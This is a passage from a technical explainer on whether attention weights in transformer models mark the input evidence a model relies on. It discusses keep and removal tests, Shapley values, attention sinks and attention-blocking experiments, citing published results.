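A keep test detects repeated evidence more easily than a removal test, because one copy should be enough to produce the answer. In the segment model, keeping only the most-attended segment gives an accuracy of 0.90, however many copies there are. Keeping one random segment gives 0.28 with one evidence segment, 0.38 with four and 0.64 with twelve. With twelve copies, attention therefore has a 26-point advantage in the keep test, while the removal test showed no advantage at any budget up to 50%.

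Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, compare these approaches for models that classify a whole collection of items, called a bag. In the standard version of this task, a bag is positive if any item in it is positive, the same rule as in the segment model. They score each item by the model's output for that item alone ("Single"), by how much the output falls when that item is removed ("One Removed"), and by the average of the two ("Combined").

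With four barks and outputs of 0.90 and 0.25, each bark scores 0.90, 0 and 0.45, and each segment without a bark scores 0.25, 0 and 0.125. "One Removed" is 0 for both, so only the other two scores distinguish barks from segments without one.

Keeping single segments fails when the answer requires several of them. For example, no single bark is enough to tell how many times a dog barked. Early and colleagues handle such interactions by running the model on many sampled subsets and fitting a linear model to the results, which takes much more computation than testing the items one at a time.

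Their models accept bags of any size, so leaving items out creates no gap. But an audio model given only one of 20 segments may fail because the recording is so unusual.

### Averaging over all subsets

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the total effect among the segments. A segment's value is its average contribution over every possible combination of the others. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) gives the formula:

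φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of segments, |S| is the number in the set S, and v(S) is the model's score when only S is present. Equivalently, one can add the segments one at a time in a random order, record how much each raises the score, and average over all orders.

In the segment model, the first evidence segment to arrive raises accuracy from 0.25 to 0.90, and later ones add nothing. Each of the m evidence segments is equally likely to arrive first, so each has a value of 0.65 / m, which is 0.65 with one segment, 0.163 with four and 0.054 with twelve. Every evidence segment therefore receives some credit, even when there are several and removing them one at a time would give them none.

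The same problem arises in other fields. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that removing one language-model agent has no effect if a clone can do the same work, though a reasonable division of credit would treat the clones equally. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which ranks and prunes text for a language model, also gives redundancy as a case where removing one item at a time fails.

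However, redundant evidence cannot be identified from Shapley values alone. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives an example with two interchangeable models, each of which achieves the full score of 1 on its own. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, the same as if each contributed half the score independently. The table extends this example to four evidence segments, with a total effect of 0.65 in every row.

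| How the four segments combine | Loss from removing one | Gain from keeping one alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0 | 0.65 | 0.163 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| All four are needed | 0.65 | 0 | 0.163 |

The Shapley values are identical in every row, but the removal and keep results together identify the arrangement. The first two numbers in each row also show why removing single segments and removing whole sets can give different results. Removing all four segments always produces a loss of 0.65, but the four separate losses add up to 0 in the first row, 0.65 in the second and 2.60 in the third.

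Exact Shapley values for 20 segments require the model's score on 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million. Sampling random orders of the segments needs fewer runs. For one question with four evidence segments, 100 orders would take about 1,900 runs and estimate each evidence segment's value of 0.163 with a standard error of about 0.03.

*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of this computation when dividing credit among the sources behind a generated answer. It breaks the answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and counts only the best source for each point. If two sources score 0.9 and 0.6 on the same point, they split the shared 0.6 equally and the better one keeps the extra 0.3, so their values are 0.6 and 0.3. The calculation is exact and needs no runs on subsets of sources. For sound, it would handle repeated barks well but not an accent, because it assumes that weak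 evidence from several segments never adds up to stronger evidence.

Shapley values also rely on heavily altered inputs. The formula gives equal total weight to every subset size, so on average about half the recording is missing. *Additive Models Explained* defines v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the segments in S and vary elsewhere as real data would. This would avoid unnatural gaps, but for audio it requires generating plausible sound for the missing parts.

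## Can attention be high where there is no evidence?

Attention can be high on parts of an input that hold no evidence. Transformers often give a large share of their attention to a few positions, such as the first token of a text or some background patches in a photograph, regardless of the content. Removing these positions may have no effect, or it may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to evidence. High attention can also fall on a position that holds information from elsewhere in the input, or on evidence against the model's answer.

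### A large weight on a small vector

An attention sink is a position that receives high attention regardless of content. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, who identified sinks in language models in 2023, traced them to softmax, according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The weights in each head must sum to 1, so attention has to go somewhere even when no position is relevant. It tends to go to the earliest tokens because every later position can attend to them.

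Attention multiplies each weight by a vector, known as the position's value vector, so a sink can take most of the attention and still contribute little. Suppose a head attends to two positions:

| Position | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) |
| Bark | 0.1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) |

The head's output is the sum, (0.09, 0.2). The bark gets a ninth of the sink's attention but contributes more than twice as much.

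Real sinks tend to have small value vectors. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that the sink had the smallest value vector in diffusion language models, which write text by refining it over several rounds, and described the same pattern in ordinary language models. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found unusually small value vectors at image tokens that act as sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

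Sinks distort the removal test most at small budgets. Suppose six of the street recording's 130 positions are sinks with the highest attention, and the 26 positions of the bark rank next. At a budget of 5%, top-attended removal takes the six sinks and none of the bark, while random removal takes about 5% of the bark. The selectivity gap would be zero or slightly negative. At 20%, top-attended removal takes the sinks and 20 of the bark's 26 positions, so the gap can be large.

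Ranking positions by their effect on the layer's output, instead of by attention alone, avoids much of this problem. In *VisiPruner*, Fan and colleagues compared the two rankings in a keep test that kept only about ten of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 image tokens from the middle layers onwards. Ranking by attention from the last text token scored 60.3 on GQA and 25.4 on MM-Vet, which requires longer answers. Ranking by effect on the output scored 61.3 and 31.9. Their method also adapts the layer and the number of tokens to each example, which may explain part of the advantage.

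### How sinks form

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how sinks form in the Llama and Qwen families of language models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way in every prompt.
2. An early feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, amplifies a few entries of its vector to extreme values.
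3. The next layer rescales the vector before calculating attention. The extreme entries dominate, so the result is almost the same whichever token came first.
4. The first position therefore has a nearly constant key. In some heads, the queries from other positions match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens.

In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced these extreme values when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them in other positions, because these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

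Attention sinks can form without extreme activations. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama 2 the length of the first token's vector jumps at the same layer where the sink appears, and suggests that the jump is a critical precursor. But when Sun and colleagues trained models from scratch with a different method of rescaling, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while their measure of how common sinks are rose from 46% to 61%. Letting the model scale down a head's output according to the input greatly reduced the sinks, which supports the idea that a sink gives a head somewhere to put attention it has no use for.

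Experimenters can't avoid the problem just by excluding the first token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and found other sinks that arise mainly in middle layers and last for varying numbers of layers. They draw less attention than the first token, but still a significant amount.

Some sinks may hold information. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token of an ordinary language model can't hold evidence from later in the input, because attention never updates it. A full stop halfway through a text, however, could collect information from the words before it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two rival accounts, one in which a sink is a null position and one in which the model stores information there for later. *BOS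 Summary* (2026) cites work suggesting that sinks can carry information about the whole input and affect what the model writes.

### Blocking attention to visual sinks

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether sinks among the image tokens matter. They noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the same irrelevant patches of a picture for both "knife" and "cup". The vectors at these patches had extreme values in the same two entries as the vector of the first text token. Kang and colleagues classed an image token as a sink if either entry was at least 20 times the vector's root-mean-square value.

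They then stopped the text from attending to these sinks, and in a separate run blocked the same number of random image tokens. On the POPE benchmark, blocking the sinks had little effect on performance, but blocking random tokens reduced it significantly (the paper reports the scores only in a chart). If high attention marked evidence, we would expect the opposite, although the threshold also counted some tokens that received little attention as sinks.

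Kang and colleagues point out two limitations. Forcing attention weights to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. They also drew new random tokens at each layer, whereas the sinks stayed largely the same.

The second difference is large. If the experiment blocked eight tokens in each of the model's 32 layers, the random draws would affect about 208 of the 576 image tokens, most of them in only one layer. Blocking sinks would hide the same few tokens from the text in almost every layer. Random blocking would therefore disturb many more tokens but hide each one in fewer layers, and it isn't clear which matters more.

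A large loss from blocking a few random tokens would also be hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' pruning results. The same model still scored 79.4 on POPE with only 144 random image tokens, compared with about 86 with the full set. The blocking itself may have caused some of the damage in the random condition. Choosing the random tokens once and blocking them in every layer would be a better control. The finding that the sinks are dispensable doesn't depend on this control, because it comes from comparing the blocked model with the unaltered one.

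Kang and colleagues also checked where the sinks were. In one collection of photographs, 90.5% of the sinks lay in the background, but so did 82.9% of all image tokens. In another, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. An image token's location is therefore a poor indicator of whether it is a sink.

### Where the freed attention goes

When one sink is removed, another can take its place. In one example in *VisiPruner*, Fan and colleagues removed the visual sinks before the first layer. The visual sinks had received a total attention of 0.053, and the text sinks in the system prompt gained 0.051, about 95% of that amount.

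Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, removed visual sinks from the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's average score over several groups of benchmarks was 52.7 with the sinks and between 52.7 and 52.8 without them. They too found that the freed attention moved to text sinks. The visual sinks' vectors were almost identical from one picture to the next, so they could convey little about any one picture.

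In the two-position example, the effect of removing the sink depends on whether another position can replace it. If another sink with the same value vector takes over the weight of 0.9, the output stays at (0.09, 0.2). If there is no substitute, the bark's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 and the output becomes (0, 2). This tenfold increase in the bark's contribution could disrupt later layers even though the sink held no evidence.

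### When removing a sink does damage

Language models can fail badly when they lose an attention sink. To save memory on long texts, a model can store keys and values for only the most recent tokens. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Keeping four initial tokens brought perplexity back to its earlier level, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts. Those four tokens carry almost no meaning, but a removal test could make them look like the most important evidence in the text.

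Deleting the first token from the input may be less harmful than dropping it from memory partway through a text. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence marker before the text, and it often becomes the sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that in models that could always see this marker during training, removing it affected only the shallowest layers, because the sink formed again at the new first token. When tokens drop out of memory partway through, the model has already processed the remaining ones, which probably explains why none of them can become the sink as easily. However, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that removing the marker from the input can substantially degrade models trained to rely on it.

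In *VisiPruner*, Fan and colleagues separated a sink's stabilizing effect from the loss of evidence. They first blocked the text's attention to all 576 image tokens in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which lowered its GQA score from 61.95 to 57.41. When they instead moved all of that attention onto a single image token, the score was 61.98. Four different choices of token gave scores between 61.55 and 61.98. The score therefore depended on the early layers having some image token to attend to, but hardly at all on the information they took from the image.

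The same comparison gave a different result in the middle layers. Blocking attention to the image lowered the score to 51.73, and moving all of that attention onto one token lowered it further, to 49.42. Having somewhere to put the attention no longer maintained the score, so the model probably needed information from particular image tokens.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on text and image sinks to other image tokens. Doing this in selected heads raised the POPE score from 85.9 to 86.5, but doing it in all heads left the model unable to generate answers, and it scored zero on three benchmarks. The change also increased attention to the image, so the loss of attention to sinks may not have been the only cause of the failure.

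The damage depends on the kind of model. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that masking the main sinks causes only minor losses in diffusion language models, where the sinks shift between rounds. Sun and colleagues also conclude that a model can be trained with far weaker sinks without predicting text any worse. But the removal test uses finished models, which may still depend on the sinks they formed in training.

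### Evidence can move before attention reaches it

Because each layer mixes information between positions, the most-attended position need not be where the evidence entered. Suppose a bark is followed by a pause, and by the upper layers 80% of the information at the pause's position has come from the bark. When the model writes "dog", a head gives the pause a weight of 0.9 and the bark 0.1. The share of the information that comes from the bark is then

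0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82

The attention map nevertheless ranks the pause first. Removing the pause from the recording leaves the bark in place, and the model can still use the bark directly or through another position, so its answer may not change. If it doesn't, the test correctly shows that the map points to the wrong part of the recording, but does not show that the model got no information from the position it attended to.

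In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so any evidence at an attended position must have entered there or earlier. But the encoders that turn sound or images into tokens usually mix information in all directions, so a token may already contain information from its surroundings before it reaches the language model. Removing a slightly wider stretch around each attended position would help if the evidence has moved only a short way.

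Evidence can also move from an image into the text positions. In *VisiPruner*, Fan and colleagues discarded every image token from layer 20 onwards, and LLaVA's GQA score fell from 61.95 to 59.13. When they discarded the tokens from layer 26 instead, the score fell only to 61.91. By then the text positions held nearly everything the model needed from the image, so high attention to a word of the question in the last layers could be attention to image information held at that word's position.

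Attention rollout, which Kim and colleagues used in their removal test, is meant to correct for mixing with a calculation much like the one above. It works poorly in deep language models. Lan and colleagues tested how well it ranked the words of the correct answer in a passage, and it scored 0.147, compared with 0.113 for a random ranking. They suggest this is because information from distant tokens fades, vectors become more alike with depth, and attention spreads out over long inputs. Rollout also ignores the size of the value vectors, so a sink with a weight of 0.9 counts in full even if its value vector is tiny.

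### Attended evidence can count against the answer

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether an input supports the model's answer or opposes it. Suppose a review mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and a classifier labels it negative. If "horrible garbage" adds 2 to the log-odds of "negative" and "good service" subtracts 1, the probability of "negative" is 0.73. Without "good service", it would be 0.88. If "good service" has the highest attention, removing it therefore makes the classifier more confident in its label.

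Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happened in models of that time, mostly recurrent and convolutional networks with attention. They removed the single input with the highest attention weight and counted a violation if the model's confidence in its original answer rose. They averaged the results over three removal methods: cutting the input out, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token or a vector of zeros. The table shows the percentage of violations on two text datasets and one set of questions about images.

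| Ranking | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The gradient can be negative, so it supplies the sign that attention lacks. Multiplying attention by the size of the input's vector did not solve the problem, because size has no sign either.

These rates overstate how often the attended input was evidence against the answer, because the test counts any rise in confidence, however small. If the top-ranked input had no real effect, small rises and falls might be about equally common, which would give a violation rate near 50%. Some of the 40% on VQA 2.0 could therefore come from image regions that hardly mattered.

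Liu and colleagues also found that the usual scores, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, were almost the same for examples with and without violations. Those scores come from removing or keeping many inputs at once, which can hide the opposite effect of the first input. In a removal test based on accuracy, opposing evidence can shrink the selectivity gap, as the corrected answers described earlier can. Recording the size of each change in log-odds, whatever its direction, would show that the model used the input.

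### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace gave two reasons to doubt that attention weights explain a text classifier's output. The weights often correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as the effect of removing each word. Jain and Wallace could also find very different sets of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if a model would give the same answer with its attention on other words, pointing to the words it did attend to does not explain the answer.

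Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real model must produce its weights from what it has learned. They therefore trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. When they used each set of weights to guide a simpler model, the original weights worked better than the alternatives, so the original attention had captured something useful about the words. They also found datasets on which equal weights for every word did about as well as learned ones. On such data, learned attention adds little to the predictions, so testing it can't be very informative.

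The alternative weights show that more than one attention map can be compatible with an answer, but they do not show that the model ignored the weights it computed. A poor correlation between attention and the effect of removing single words is also inconclusive, because when evidence is repeated, removing one word at a time can miss words the model uses. However, weights that help a simpler model may identify useful words without showing how the original model reached its answer.

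### Removing an input or blocking attention to it

Testing whether attention was the route for the evidence requires attention blocking, but the conclusion depends on which links the experimenter blocks:

| Intervention | What the model loses | What a selective effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bark from the recording | the bark, in every layer and head | the model's answers depend on the bark |
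| Block all attention to the bark's positions | what other positions could read there | the information passed through those positions |
| Block attention from the answer to those positions in chosen layers | only the direct links in those layers | those links were part of the route |

The third is the most direct test of the claim that attention was the route. Serrano and Smith's erasures are also relevant to this claim because they acted on the attention layer itself, unlike the removals in the audio test.

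A lack of effect is harder to interpret. If blocking the direct links changes nothing, information about the bark may have reached the answer through another layer or position. Kang and colleagues blocked only the links from visual sinks to the text, so other image tokens could still pick up information from the sinks and pass it on. In 2026, Fan and colleagues removed the sinks from the input, which also closed those indirect routes, and performance still did not fall.

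Blocking can also lower accuracy by redistributing attention, as in the early layers of LLaVA. A useful control is to move the blocked attention to one neutral position, so that the total attention to the image or recording stays the same. If accuracy recovers, the redistribution caused the drop. If it doesn't, lost information is the more likely cause.

The middle layers of LLaVA provide fairly good evidence that image information the model uses can reach the text through its strongest attention. In *VisiPruner*, Fan and colleagues blocked the text's attention to the most-attended tenth of the image tokens in layers 9 to 15, and the GQA score fell from 61.95 to 54.09. That drop was about three quarters of the loss from blocking the whole image in those layers. Blocking the least-attended tenth left the score at 61.93. *VisiPruner* does not report a random tenth for comparison, but the difference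 between the top and bottom tenths is large. In the first two layers, blocking the most-attended tenth left the score at 62.0, so an attention map from those layers would have highlighted tokens the model could do without.
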